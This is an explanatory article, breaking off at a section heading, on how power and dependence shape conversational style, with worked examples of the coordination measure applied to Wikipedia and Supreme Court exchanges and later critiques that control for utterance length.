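# How Power Differences Shape Human Conversation, and How the Findings Are Used to Test AI Systems

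## What does it mean to have power in a conversation?

Social psychologists, sociologists and linguists study how conversation changes when one person outranks the other or needs something from them. They look at how each person speaks and how much weight each gives to the other's words. Most of their evidence comes from people, but some of these researchers have recently run similar tests on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by telling the models to play unequal roles.

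In an example from *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026), a school principal wants more science in the history lessons. The principal suggests a module on the Industrial Revolution that the physics and biology teachers would help design, and asks how the history teacher feels about forming a small team. The teacher calls it a fantastic idea, adds a thought about public health in the growing cities, and proposes a meeting. The principal offers to find a time. A language model wrote both parts, so the exchange illustrates what researchers look for but is not evidence of how people talk.

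Power could affect a conversation like this one in four ways. The teacher may echo the principal's style, for instance by using articles or prepositions more often right after the principal has used them. This is called language coordination, and the weaker party is said to do more of it. The principal may say "we" more and "I" less than the teacher does. The teacher may find the plan more convincing than the same plan from a colleague, which is authority bias if the principal knows no more about the matter than the colleague. If the principal had asked the teacher to raise a pupil's exam mark without cause, the teacher might have done it because of who was asking, which would be harmful compliance.

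### Power and dependence

To study how power shapes conversation, researchers have to identify who has power over whom. *The Bases of Social Power* (French and Raven, 1959) defines one person's power over another as the maximum influence the first could have on the second, whether or not the first ever tries to use it. By this definition, a principal who rarely gives orders may have as much power as one who gives ten a day.

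In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) asked where power comes from. His answer became a foundation of exchange theory, which treats social relations as exchanges of things that people value. He treated power as a property of the relation, not of either party, because the same person can dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. He therefore thought scholars were wrong to call a person powerful without saying over whom.

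What creates it is dependence. A depends on B when A wants something that B can grant or refuse. Two things fix how much: dependence rises with how strongly A wants it, and falls with how easily A could get it elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. Emerson then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance in B that A could overcome, and took as his premise that this equals B's dependence on A. Since dependence usually runs both ways, each relation has two equations:

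P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

A's advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A. It can be zero, with neither dominating, even when each has a great deal of power over the other, as with two business partners who would each be ruined without the other. Emerson gave no unit for power or dependence and expected each research setting to need its own measure.

Emerson gave the example of two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates and take turns deciding what to play. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. B wants to play as much as before and A is no stronger or cleverer, but A now has someone else to play with. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate, with B agreeing more often. The example is hypothetical, but he also reported evidence from two experiments, in which people conformed more to a group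 the more they cared about it, and less when other groups accepted them.

The equations don't include rank, so a person of equal rank can hold power. Suppose a teacher must find someone to take her Friday class or miss a medical appointment. If only one colleague is free, that colleague has real power over her until the end of the week. If five are free, each has very little, though she needs the favour just as badly. Similarly, a committee member who wants a motion to pass depends more on colleagues who lean against it than on those who already support it, because the opponents would have to change their minds. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Echoes of Power*, used such disagreements among Wikipedia editors and before the US Supreme Court to study dependence with rank held roughly constant.

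### Rank, and the feeling of power

Status is the rank, formal or informal, that others in a group recognise. People of high rank tend to control things that others want, so others usually depend on them. This makes status and dependence hard to separate outside special cases like the vote.

Emerson tried to explain status as a result of dependence. A group's most valued members are also the ones other groups would most readily accept, so they need the group least and are most likely to leave. The group keeps them by giving them recognition, which many people prize and which is easy to give. If he was right, some of the agreement and praise that a junior person offers a senior one gives the senior person a reason to value the relationship, which gives the junior person a little power in return. This is a plausible explanation of everyday deference, but Emerson supported it with invented numbers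 for a group of five, not with recorded conversation.

Formal authority, on his account, is power within limits that the group sets. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. These limits make harmful compliance puzzling, because people obey instructions that seem well outside what the authority is entitled to ask.

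A job title is also a poor guide to how powerful its holder feels. *The language of power* (Körner, Overbeck and colleagues, 2024) separates several ideas that everyday speech runs together. Rank is a person's position in a hierarchy, while sense of power is the person's belief that he or she can influence others and make decisions. Dominance and prestige are two routes to rank. A dominant person gains rank through fear, threats and coercion, while a person with prestige gains it through knowledge or skill that others respect and willingly defer to. Two school principals hold the same post, but if staff obey one because she can ruin their careers and the other because she has usually been right, there is little reason to expect the two to talk alike.

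The three traits seem to be distinct, at least in how people see themselves. Körner and colleagues had 200 adults fill in questionnaires in German on all three. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, sense of power correlated with prestige at 0.62 but with dominance at only 0.38. Dominance and prestige correlated at only 0.20. Strangers who rated each person from a self-description of about fifty words distinguished the traits less clearly, and their ratings of power and dominance correlated at 0.73. This may be because they had so little information, and people may see bosses they know differently. Still, the result is a reason not to use an onlooker's impression of a speaker's power as a measure of how powerful the speaker feels.

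### Three ways to obtain a power difference

Researchers can compare more and less powerful people by studying an existing difference in power, creating one in a laboratory, or asking people how powerful they feel.

Real roles are useful to study because something is at stake. A lawyer before a judge wants to win, and a student who writes to a professor may need an extension. But people do not end up in these roles by chance. Wikipedia's administrators, for example, are editors who sought extra rights over the site and won an election to get them. If administrators write differently from other editors, the position may have changed how they write, or they may have won it because they already wrote that way. Roles also come with different tasks. Judges mostly ask questions and lawyers mostly answer them, so an effect of the task can be mistaken for an effect of power.

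One partial remedy is to follow the same people through a promotion. Personality changes slowly, so a shift in someone's language soon after a promotion is hard to attribute to personality. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues could make this comparison because Wikipedia records the date of every administrator election. But new administrators take on new duties along with their new status, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

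Researchers can study power that people already hold, or they can assign it at random in a laboratory. *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014) reports five studies that together used both approaches. According to The American Scholar's *The Powerless I*, one study used real emails, such as those between a student and a professor, and elsewhere the researchers made a randomly chosen member of a group its leader. Random assignment allows a claim about cause because leaders and followers do not differ on average beforehand, so if they talk differently afterward, the assignment produced the difference.

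A participant who leads for half an hour in an experiment has little power. The leader has almost nothing to grant or refuse, so in Emerson's terms the followers hardly depend on the leader. A real hierarchy might therefore have an effect even if such an experiment shows none, and any effect that does appear may partly come from participants acting out their idea of how a leader talks.

Researchers can measure how powerful people feel by asking them directly in a questionnaire. Körner and colleagues had 200 adults rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "my ideas and opinions are often ignored". They also asked each person to write a self-description of up to five sentences, then compared its wording with the questionnaire score. People with a stronger sense of power tended to use fewer tentative words such as "maybe" (a correlation of −0.17).

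A correlation like that is weak, and it doesn't show what causes what. Feeling powerless may lead a person to hedge, or hedging may lead others to ignore the person, who then feels powerless. An outgoing temperament could also produce both the confidence and the plain wording. In addition, the first of Körner and colleagues' two studies was exploratory. They set no hypotheses in advance and compared dozens of word categories with three traits, so some correlations of this size would turn up by chance. They acknowledged this and interpreted the sizes of the correlations instead of relying on significance tests.

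Each of the three methods suits a different question. Randomly assigning power gives the best evidence that power causes a change in speech, and studying people in real roles gives the best evidence that a change occurs in real life. Neither reveals much about what speakers feel, so researchers have to ask them. A finding supported by two or three of the methods deserves much more trust than one supported by a single method, however large the sample.

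### Counting small words

A researcher comparing two groups must choose which features of their speech to compare. The obvious signs of deference are specific to a setting. For example, "Your Honor" identifies the lawyers in a courtroom transcript almost perfectly, but it wouldn't help in a staff room. Much of the research on power and language therefore counts function words, which are short words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions that hold a sentence together and carry style more than content.

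These words turn up whatever the topic is, so a measure built on them can be used in both a courtroom and an online forum. Speakers also pay little attention to them. A teacher who wants to please the principal can decide to praise the plan, but is unlikely to decide to use more prepositions. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used eight categories, containing 451 words in all: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, prepositions and quantifiers (words such as "many" or "few"). Each category that a researcher counts is a style marker.

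Researchers usually do the counting with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, from the laboratory of the psychologist James Pennebaker. The idea behind it, as Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010) write in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, is that everyday words reflect who people are and what social relationships they are in. LIWC looks up each word of a text in a dictionary that assigns words to categories, then calculates the share of the text that falls into each category. For an early version, Chung and Pennebaker report, groups of judges rated how well about 2,000 words and word stems fitted each of several dozen categories, including pronouns, articles, negative emotion and religion. The 2015 version has more than 90 categories.

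For example, the principal asks the teacher, "How do you feel about forming a small team with them to brainstorm ideas?" Of the 14 words in this question, one (about 7 per cent) is an article, "a", and two (about 14 per cent) are personal pronouns, "you" and "them".

One weakness of this method is that a single word can change the result a lot in a short text. The self-descriptions in the study by Körner and colleagues averaged 49 words, so one extra "maybe" raised a person's share of tentative words by about two percentage points. The program's dictionary also covered only about 84 per cent of the words people wrote. Random noise of this kind matters less in longer texts, and the larger studies have tens of thousands of exchanges.

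Hunter and Grant's *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective* discusses an objection that a bigger sample would not answer. A program that counts words gives the same answer every time, but critics of automated analysis doubt that it can catch what a careful human reader would notice about how a word is used. For example, "we" includes the listener as a partner in "we could meet on Tuesday" but may well mean "you" in "we need those reports by Friday", and LIWC counts both as the same word. The counts are therefore solid evidence that two groups word things differently, but much weaker evidence of why.

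### Why speakers adjust to each other

To explain why people echo each other, most researchers start from communication accommodation theory. The social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues began developing it in the 1970s because they felt that linguists were describing how speech varied between situations without explaining why. They later extended the theory beyond speech to gesture and other behaviour. Its two basic terms are convergence, which means shifting towards the other person's way of communicating, and divergence, which means accentuating the difference. A job applicant converges by picking up the interviewer's vocabulary, while a young professor might diverge by speaking more formally than students of nearly the same age to remind them who is teaching. A speaker can do both at once, for example by matching the other person's pace while keeping a regional accent. Language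 coordination is a form of convergence that involves only function words.

According to the theory, speakers converge to win approval, since people tend to like those who resemble them, and to make themselves easier to follow. They diverge to protect an identity, as when members of a group keep their own way of speaking in front of outsiders.

How listeners react to the shift depends on why they think the speaker made it. In a Canadian experiment, French-speaking listeners responded more warmly to an English speaker's switch into French when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers than when they thought the situation had forced it. People can also shift too far, as when someone uses baby talk with an elderly person who doesn't need it.

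Power affects convergence through the desire for approval. The teacher probably needs the principal's good opinion more than the principal needs the teacher's, so the teacher should converge more. Emerson's reasoning supports the same prediction, since approval is something one person can grant and another can need. But Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues point to rival theories in which high-status speakers converge more because they want to be understood. A principal who needs a new policy carried out correctly, for example, has good reason to explain it in the teachers' own terms.

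## Do people with less power echo the style of people with more?

Accommodation theory predicts that people with less power will echo more, because they have more need of approval. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trace the opposite prediction, that people of high status adapt more in order to be understood, to Bell's *Language Style as Audience Design* (1984). Bell's argument is more plausible for vocabulary than for function words, since a principal who matches a teacher's use of articles does little to help her understand him. Both motives could be at work in the same conversation, and it takes evidence to determine which is stronger.

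### Early evidence from voices

The earliest studies measured how voices sound. Natale (1975), in *Convergence of Mean Vocal Intensity in Dyadic Communication as a Function of Social Desirability*, found that people who cared more about making a good impression shifted their loudness further towards their partner's. This fits the idea that people adjust their speech to win approval. But it is weak evidence about power, because a boss may want approval as much as a trainee does.

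*A Nonverbal Signal in Voices of Interview Partners* (Gregory and Webster, 1996) analysed interviews by Larry King, an American talk show host. King adapted his voice more to high-status guests, such as President Clinton, than to lower-status guests. He adapted the low frequencies that listeners hear as pitch and tone, which are very hard to control on purpose.

King was only one interviewer, and he may have treated a president differently for reasons other than rank, such as having prepared more. Dippong (2020), in *Status and Vocal Accommodation in Small Groups*, objects more generally that most research on voices, including the King study, started from a difference between two voices and inferred the hierarchy from it, usually with ratings from people outside the conversation. Researchers therefore could not tell whether they were measuring status or a domineering manner. Kalkhoff and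 colleagues (2017) took the same approach to televised debates between another host, Piers Morgan, and three guests. The differences in voice predicted how dominant viewers thought each speaker was, but not how much prestige they thought the speaker had.

Dippong assigned status at random to test whether status itself changes the voice. He put 92 students into same-sex pairs and had each student take either one or three ability tests. The scores were fictitious, and one student in each pair was told that he or she had done much better than the other. The two then talked through headphones, without meeting, and agreed on how to rank fifteen items by their value to people stranded on the moon.

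Dippong scored how steady the low frequencies in each student's voice stayed compared with the partner's, reasoning that whoever adapts more will vary more. In the 41 pairs he analysed, higher-status students averaged 0.73 and lower-status students 0.45. The gap was larger when the status difference was larger. After adjustment for pitch, speaking time and personal background, it was about 0.41 when the students had taken three tests and about 0.15 when they had taken one, though the smaller gap could be due to chance.

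Because Dippong assigned the status himself, this is good evidence that status affected the students' voices, but weaker evidence that the lower-status students were moving towards their partners. The score shows who varied more, not in which direction, and Dippong left out three pairs whose voices did not match at all. In the remaining pairs, the voices resembled each other but did not grow more alike, as their frequencies correlated at 0.51 on average in the first third of the conversation and at 0.39 in the last third. The lower-status students might also have sounded unsteady because they were nervous after hearing that they had done worse on three tests in a row.

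### The Watergate transcripts

Even a firm result about voices might not apply to function words, because speakers can converge on one feature while diverging on another. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) studied words in *Linguistic Style Matching in Social Interaction*. Part of their evidence came from fifteen transcripts of the Watergate tapes, which President Nixon secretly recorded in the White House. The speakers are Nixon and three of his aides.

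A president clearly has more power than his staff, yet Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues described the Watergate results as mixed in the first draft of their paper, saying that the effect of power depended on the feature of style. They dropped that remark from the published version and described the earlier studies as supportive but small.

The Watergate tapes also helped convince Pennebaker that matching reflects how closely people are attending to each other, rather than how much they like each other, as he had assumed. According to Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*, he began to doubt that assumption when he heard a radio play in which a couple who were breaking up used almost identical language. On the tapes, he and his colleague found about as much matching in very hostile conversations as in very friendly ones. If he is right, a junior person may echo a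 senior one simply because junior people have to listen carefully. Wanting approval would then be only one of several reasons to pay attention.

### A measure of who follows whom

To test the prediction about power, researchers need to know who is adapting to whom. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used a measure that compares each reply with the remark just before it and gives each person a separate score. A single score for how similar two people sound would not show which of them was adapting.

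Call the person who makes the remark *a* and the person who replies *b*, and let *m* be one style marker, such as articles. An utterance contains *m* if it has at least one word from that category. The coordination of *b* towards *a* is then:

C(b towards a) = P(reply contains m, given that the utterance answered contained m) − P(reply contains m)

Suppose a principal makes 100 remarks to a teacher, who replies to each, and 60 of the remarks contain an article. The teacher uses an article in 42 of the 60 replies to those remarks (0.70) and in 62 of all 100 replies (0.62). The teacher's coordination towards the principal on articles is therefore 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08. A score of zero would mean that the teacher was equally likely to use an article whether or not the principal had, and a negative score would mean that the teacher was less likely to use one after the principal had.

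The baseline is the teacher's usual rate of using articles in conversation with this principal. Using many articles with everyone, or more with the principal than with friends, doesn't count as echoing unless the articles tend to come right after the principal's own.

The measure is asymmetric because each person's score uses only that person's replies. The principal's score comes from the principal's replies to the teacher, and it could be 0.01 or 0.15 whatever the teacher's score is. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues therefore tested two predictions, that people coordinate more towards the powerful than towards the less powerful and that powerful people coordinate less than others do. Neither prediction follows from the other. For instance, everyone might echo administrators more than they echo others, while administrators echo other people as much as anyone does.

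A little algebra shows what the score depends on. In the example, 40 of the principal's remarks had no article, and 20 of the teacher's replies to those did, a rate of 0.50. The teacher was thus 20 percentage points more likely to use an article after the principal had used one. The measure turns this into 0.08 because the overall rate of 0.62 already includes the replies that followed an article. In general:

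C(b towards a) = (share of a's utterances without m) × (reply rate after m − reply rate without m)

Here that is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. The second factor is at most 1, so the score cannot exceed the share of *a*'s utterances that lack the marker, which is 0.40 here.

If the principal used an article in every remark, that share would be zero, and so would the teacher's coordination, whatever the teacher did. This is sensible because there would be no article-free remarks to show how the teacher replies without a prompt. Now suppose the principal used a quantifier in only 5 of 100 remarks, and the teacher used one in reply to exactly those five. The score would be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, which is also sensible because such a match on a rare word is very unlikely to be an accident.

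However, the formula can give different scores to people who echo to the same degree. A teacher who is 20 percentage points more likely to use an article after a remark that contains one than after a remark that doesn't scores 0.08 with a principal who uses articles in 60 per cent of remarks, but only 0.02 with one who uses them in 90 per cent. Long remarks nearly always contain an article, so two groups can get different scores merely because one makes longer remarks. Later researchers therefore added controls for utterance length.

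To compare groups, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues pooled each speaker's replies to everyone in the target group, such as all administrators. They then averaged the scores across speakers, weighting each speaker equally so that a few very active people could not decide the result. They also averaged across the eight markers. Some people had too few exchanges for a score on every marker, so the researchers calculated this average in three ways: leaving those people out, filling each gap with the group's average, and using only the markers each person had scores for.

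### What happened on Wikipedia

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues wanted conversations whose outcome mattered to the speakers. They collected 240,436 exchanges from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles, and another 32,000 from discussions accompanying administrator elections. They also used 50,389 spoken exchanges from 204 US Supreme Court cases. Wikipedia editors mostly cooperate and write to each other with delays between replies, while opposing sides in court argue aloud, so a pattern that appears in both settings is unlikely to come from the customs of either one.

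On Wikipedia, people coordinated more towards administrators than towards other editors, as the theory predicts. The result was the same whether the researchers looked only at replies by administrators or only at replies by others. Repetition of whole phrases did not explain it either. When the researchers checked conjunctions, only 3.5 per cent of exchanges repeated a two-word phrase containing a conjunction, and the difference remained significant without those exchanges.

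The second prediction was that administrators would coordinate less than other editors, but they coordinated more. Taken alone, this result seems to support Bell's view that high-status people adapt to be understood.

But administrators are not a random selection of editors, so the researchers looked at how they had written before their election. Future administrators already coordinated more than editors who never gained the position. Ambition alone does not explain this, because candidates who went on to win coordinated more in the discussions of their own candidacies than those who lost, though both had wanted the job. It seems that people who become administrators already tend to echo others.

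Echoing voters may even help a candidate win. *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon* reports that when people with low power echoed more, others had a better impression of them, in both rapport and attractiveness. Candidates could benefit in the same way, though the Wikipedia data cannot show whether echoing won anyone votes.

To separate the effect of position from that of personality, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues compared administrators with themselves before and after promotion, leaving a month's gap around the election. The administrators coordinated less after promotion, as the theory predicts, and the result held when the researchers included only editors with enough conversations in both periods. Other editors coordinated more towards the new administrators than before. Both changes were steepest in the second month after the election, perhaps because everyone needed time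 to get used to the new rank.

This comparison is the best evidence in the study. Editors coordinated less after promotion, but they should have coordinated more if high-status people echoed others in order to be understood. A change in how much they wrote doesn't explain the drop either. Editors who post more replies tend to coordinate more, whether or not they are administrators, and newly promoted administrators posted more than before, so on that basis their coordination should have risen.

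New administrators also take on new duties, which could have changed their writing. The unsuccessful candidates' duties stayed the same, but they still coordinated more after their defeat than before it. The researchers suggest that losing made them more aware that they lacked status.

Another possible explanation doesn't involve status. Editors may do best in elections when they have recently been unusually attentive to others, and worst when they have been unusually inattentive. Both groups would then return to their normal levels, so the winners' coordination would fall and the losers' would rise, as happened. But this doesn't explain why other editors, who had not been elected to anything, began to echo the winners more.

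### What happened in the Supreme Court

In a Supreme Court hearing, each side's lawyer usually has thirty minutes to argue before the nine Justices, who interrupt with questions and later decide the case by majority vote. The 204 cases involved 311 lawyers and 11 Justices. Of the lawyers, 73 per cent appeared only once, so no small group of lawyers could have produced the results. A few Justices could still have had a large effect on the results, because there were only 11 and two of them said very little.

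Lawyers echoed the Justices' style significantly more than the Justices echoed theirs. Lawyers also echoed the Chief Justice's style more than that of the other Justices, who have an equal vote but lower rank.

The difference between lawyers and Justices may partly reflect their tasks, because answers tend to reuse the grammar of questions. A lawyer asked "Is there a case on this point?" will naturally begin "There is a case", whether or not the person asking has any power. Comparing the Chief Justice with the other Justices avoids this problem, since all of them ask questions.

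The study's test of dependence assumes that a lawyer depends most on the Justices who lean the other way. The researchers could not observe how each Justice leaned at the hearing, so they used the final vote instead. They called a Justice favourable if he or she voted for the lawyer's side and unfavourable if not. Lawyers often have a fair idea in advance of how a Justice leans, since many Justices have well-known judicial philosophies.

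Lawyers coordinated more towards unfavourable Justices than towards favourable ones, and unfavourable Justices coordinated less towards lawyers than favourable Justices did. The theory predicts both results, and rank cannot explain them because every Justice outranks every lawyer. Similarly, in Wikipedia's elections, where voters can change their votes until the election ends, voters coordinated more towards people who had voted the other way than towards people who had voted as they had.

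Pennebaker's idea about attention could explain part of this. A hostile question takes more care to answer than a friendly one, so a lawyer may listen to it more closely and echo it, even without depending on the Justice. Attention does not as easily explain why unfavourable Justices echo the lawyers less, unless they had already made up their minds and stopped listening. That is possible, but it is close to the dependence explanation, in which a Justice who needs nothing from the lawyer has less reason to listen.

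The final vote also may not show how a Justice leaned when the hearing began. A Justice who started undecided might have echoed a lawyer more because the lawyer's argument was persuasive. The echoing would then be a sign of agreement rather than power. This seems unlikely to account for all the results, because it doesn't explain why lawyers echo the Justices who vote against them more than those who vote for them.

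### Women and men before the Court

In the Court's data, female lawyers coordinated more towards the Justices than male lawyers did, and the Justices coordinated more towards male lawyers than towards female ones.

One reading is that gender works like rank. If people in the courtroom gave women less status than men, the theory would explain why women echoed the Justices more and why the Justices echoed women less. The other reading is that women and men have different conversational habits, regardless of status. Women might adapt more to whoever is speaking, as some Wikipedia editors did before they held any office.

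Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues did not claim to know which reading is right. The first directly explains the Justices' behaviour as well as the lawyers'. A habit of female lawyers might explain why Justices echo them less, but only indirectly, because a Justice's score depends partly on how often the lawyer uses each marker. If female lawyers used articles or prepositions in a larger share of their utterances, the Justices' scores towards them would be lower even if the Justices treated everyone alike. On Wikipedia the researchers could follow the same people through a change of status, but they could not separate status from habit in a comparable way in the court data.

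### How well does echoing reveal rank?

A difference between groups can be statistically significant and still be too small to reveal much about a particular conversation. One way to judge the size of the effect is to measure how often a computer can use it to identify the higher-ranking person. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a program to guess which of two people who had talked to each other, such as a Justice and a lawyer, ranked higher. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

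They gave the program one of three kinds of information. The first was coordination, meaning which of the two people coordinated more towards the other on each of the eight markers and on their average. The second was plain style, meaning how often each person used each marker and how long their utterances were. The third was every word each person used, about 20,000 features. The researchers then tested each version of the program both in the setting where it had been trained and in the other one.

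| Percentage of correct guesses | Trained and tested on Wikipedia | Trained and tested on the Court | Trained on the Court, tested on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, tested on the Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 57.7 | 70.4 | 57.1 | 55.0 |
| Plain style | 59.2 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| All words | 51.4 | 99.5 | 45.2 | 40.1 |

Within the Court, the program could tell who had higher rank almost perfectly from words alone, because phrases such as "Your Honor" identify the lawyers. When it applied what it had learned from those words to Wikipedia, it was right only 45.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. When it learned from Wikipedia and was tested on the Court, it was right only 40.1 per cent of the time. Presumably some of the words that went with high rank in one setting went with low rank in the other.

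Coordination was the only kind of information that let the program do significantly better than chance in a new setting. This is the strongest support for the claim that the link between power and echoing is general. A researcher could also apply the measure to private messages after removing every word that reveals their topic.

In three of the four tests, the program had modest success using coordination. It was right 55 to 58 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Within the Court it was right 70.4 per cent of the time, but the habit of answering questions could also have helped it there. In an informal trial, two people who knew Wikipedia well picked out the administrator about 70 per cent of the time, so the text evidently contains more information about rank than coordination captures.

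These results come only from pairs who had enough exchanges for the researchers to calculate a score on all eight markers. A single reply would reveal far less. *Mark My Words!*, an earlier study of Twitter by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), likewise found only a weak correlation between coordination and follower count, although follower count is a rough guide to status at best. A difference this small can show up reliably across tens of thousands of exchanges, but someone listening to one principal and one teacher would almost certainly not notice it.

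## Does the link between power and echoing survive stricter measurement?

Utterance length alone can produce a positive coordination score, even when nobody is echoing anybody, because long utterances are likely to contain any given style marker and tend to get long replies.

Suppose a principal makes 100 remarks to a teacher, 50 short and 50 long. Articles appear in 20 per cent of the short remarks and 80 per cent of the long ones. The teacher gives short replies to short remarks and long replies to long ones. Her short and long replies contain articles at the same two rates whether or not the principal has just used one, so she is not echoing the principal's articles. But 40 of the principal's 50 remarks with an article are long, and so are her replies to them. About 34 of her 50 replies to remarks with an article therefore contain one too (0.68), compared with 50 of all 100 replies (0.50).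 Her coordination score is the difference, 0.18.

Now suppose the principal always replies briefly, however long the teacher's remark. The principal's score is zero, and a researcher would conclude that the weaker party echoes the stronger one, when the only real difference is that the teacher gives long answers to long remarks and the principal doesn't.

The coordination score that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used subtracts the replier's normal rate of using a marker. An older score, linguistic style matching, does not, so it can mistake two people who have always talked alike for people who are echoing each other. For one marker, the older score is:

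Style matching = 1 − |a's rate − b's rate| / (a's rate + b's rate)

*A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations* (Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank, 2016) gives an extreme case in which one person uses a marker in half of all messages, and the other uses it only in reply to messages that lack it. Both rates are 0.5, so the style matching score is 1, a perfect match, even though the second person does the opposite of echoing. The coordination score would be 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

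### What happens when length is controlled

In *Not that much power*, Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018) tested whether utterance length could explain the link between power and echoing. They suspected that most echoing is priming, in which hearing or reading a word makes it easier to produce again, without any social motive. They used the same Wikipedia and Supreme Court conversations as the original study but counted 14 markers instead of eight. The additions included negations, such as "not", and words of certainty, such as "always".

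Their first model predicted whether a reply would contain a marker:

log-odds of the marker in the reply = β0 + β1 × count + β2 × power + β3 × (count × power)

"Count" is the number of times the marker appeared in the preceding utterance, on a logarithmic scale. "Power" is 1 if the preceding speaker was a Justice or an administrator and 0 otherwise. β1 measures echoing in general, and β3 measures how much stronger echoing is when the preceding speaker has power.

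In the Court data, β3 was 0.078 and clearly above zero, as the original study would predict. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each group, the echoing coefficient was 0.416 towards Justices and 0.272 towards lawyers. On Wikipedia, β3 was not significant across all 14 markers. The researchers therefore kept the five markers with the strongest results, which gave coefficients of 0.424 towards administrators and 0.386 towards other editors.

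The researchers then added the length of the preceding utterance and its interactions with the other two variables. The coefficient for the effect of power on echoing fell to −0.103 in the Court, so at a given length lawyers echoed Justices less than Justices echoed lawyers. On Wikipedia it fell to 0.001, even though they had chosen the markers most likely to show an effect.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the original result arose because power and utterance length are correlated, but the correlations are tiny (−0.059 in the Court and −0.018 on Wikipedia). Another part of their model explains the result better. A long question from a Justice made any given marker much more likely in the lawyer's answer, while a long speech from a lawyer had a much smaller effect on the Justice's reply (coefficients of about 0.31 and 0.08). We would expect this if lawyers answer long questions at length and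 Justices respond to long speeches with a brief question, much like the teacher and the principal above. When the researchers removed this difference from the model, the effect of power became positive again in both settings, but the model fitted the data less well.

This is a strong objection to comparing lawyers with Justices, whose tasks are so different. It weakens the rest of the original study less, because Xu and colleagues did not retest the comparison of administrators before and after promotion, or of lawyers' replies to favourable and unfavourable Justices. They also controlled only for the length of the first utterance in each pair, not the reply. Their model allowed people to differ in how often they used a marker but not in how strongly they echoed. With only 11 Justices, one or two unusual ones could make the reversal in the Court look more certain than it is.

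Their explanation in terms of priming is also incomplete, because it fits opposite results and would not have predicted either. Longer utterances went with weaker echoing in the Court and stronger echoing on Wikipedia. The researchers cite earlier work in support of each direction. Markers spread over a long utterance may be less noticeable, which would weaken echoing, but long utterances may also have less predictable content, which people echo more.

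A follow-up by Xu, Cole and Reitter, *Linguistic alignment is affected more by lexical surprisal rather than social power*, replaced length with surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words of an utterance are. The effect of power again disappeared on Wikipedia and reversed in the Court. However, they added up the surprisal of every word, so longer utterances nearly always have more of it, and the result does not independently confirm the earlier one. When they controlled instead for how closely the uses of a marker cluster together, a small positive effect of power remained on Wikipedia (0.059).

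### A more sensitive measure

Poor measurement can also hide an effect. Earlier work on Twitter had found no clear link between power and echoing, but many pairs of users exchange only two messages, too few for a reliable score. Doyle and colleagues therefore built a hierarchical model that estimates echoing for each pair but pulls the estimate towards the average for similar pairs when there is little data. The model also measures echoing as a change in odds instead of percentage points. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a 50 per cent chance to 60 per cent and a 90 per cent chance to about 93 per cent. The model treats these two increases as equally strong echoing, so researchers can compare common markers with rare ones.

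The researchers first tested the model on 500 simulated pairs whose true degree of echoing they had set. It recovered that degree about equally well for common and rare markers. The coordination score was lower for common markers than for rare ones with the same true echoing, and the style matching score was highest when there was no echoing.

They then analysed 228,923 real tweets, comparing replies to people who had at least 100 times as many followers as the replier with all other replies. The coordination score showed no extra echoing towards popular users on any marker. The hierarchical model showed more echoing on five of the 14 markers and less on one, the we-words. In replies to verified users, it showed more echoing on three markers and less on none. Chance would rarely produce five positive results out of 14, but the effect was missing from most markers, so it is not a general one.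 The researchers also did not control for message length, although it could vary little under Twitter's 140-character limit.

Power most affected markers that shape a claim, mostly words such as "maybe", "never" and "without", rather than grammatical words such as articles. Similarly, four of the five markers that Xu and colleagues kept for the Wikipedia data were of this kind. Doyle and colleagues speculate that the more powerful person chooses how to frame a topic and the other person goes along with it. If they are right, some of what researchers call echoing of style is closer to agreement about how to discuss the subject.

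### Influence without a title

People on Wikipedia might want to please others besides administrators. In *Centre Stage*, Noble and Fernández (2015) mapped who replied to whom among 25,822 editors and measured how central each editor was in the network. One of their measures counts how often an editor lies on the shortest path between two others, and another is higher for editors whose contacts are well connected.

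Editors echoed administrators more than non-administrators, with average scores of about 0.019 and 0.005. The researchers expressed such differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. For administrators, d was about 0.2, which means a randomly chosen administrator would have received more echoing than a randomly chosen non-administrator about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the most central editors, d was between 0.32 and 0.35. Among these editors, being an administrator made no significant difference, though the group had only 319 people, each highly central on at least one measure.

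This suggests that informal standing matters at least as much as rank, but the study used the coordination score without controlling for length, so the objection about length still applies. People may also echo central editors for a reason unrelated to power. Noble and Fernández point out that newcomers may copy central members to learn how the community writes.

### Experiments that assign power

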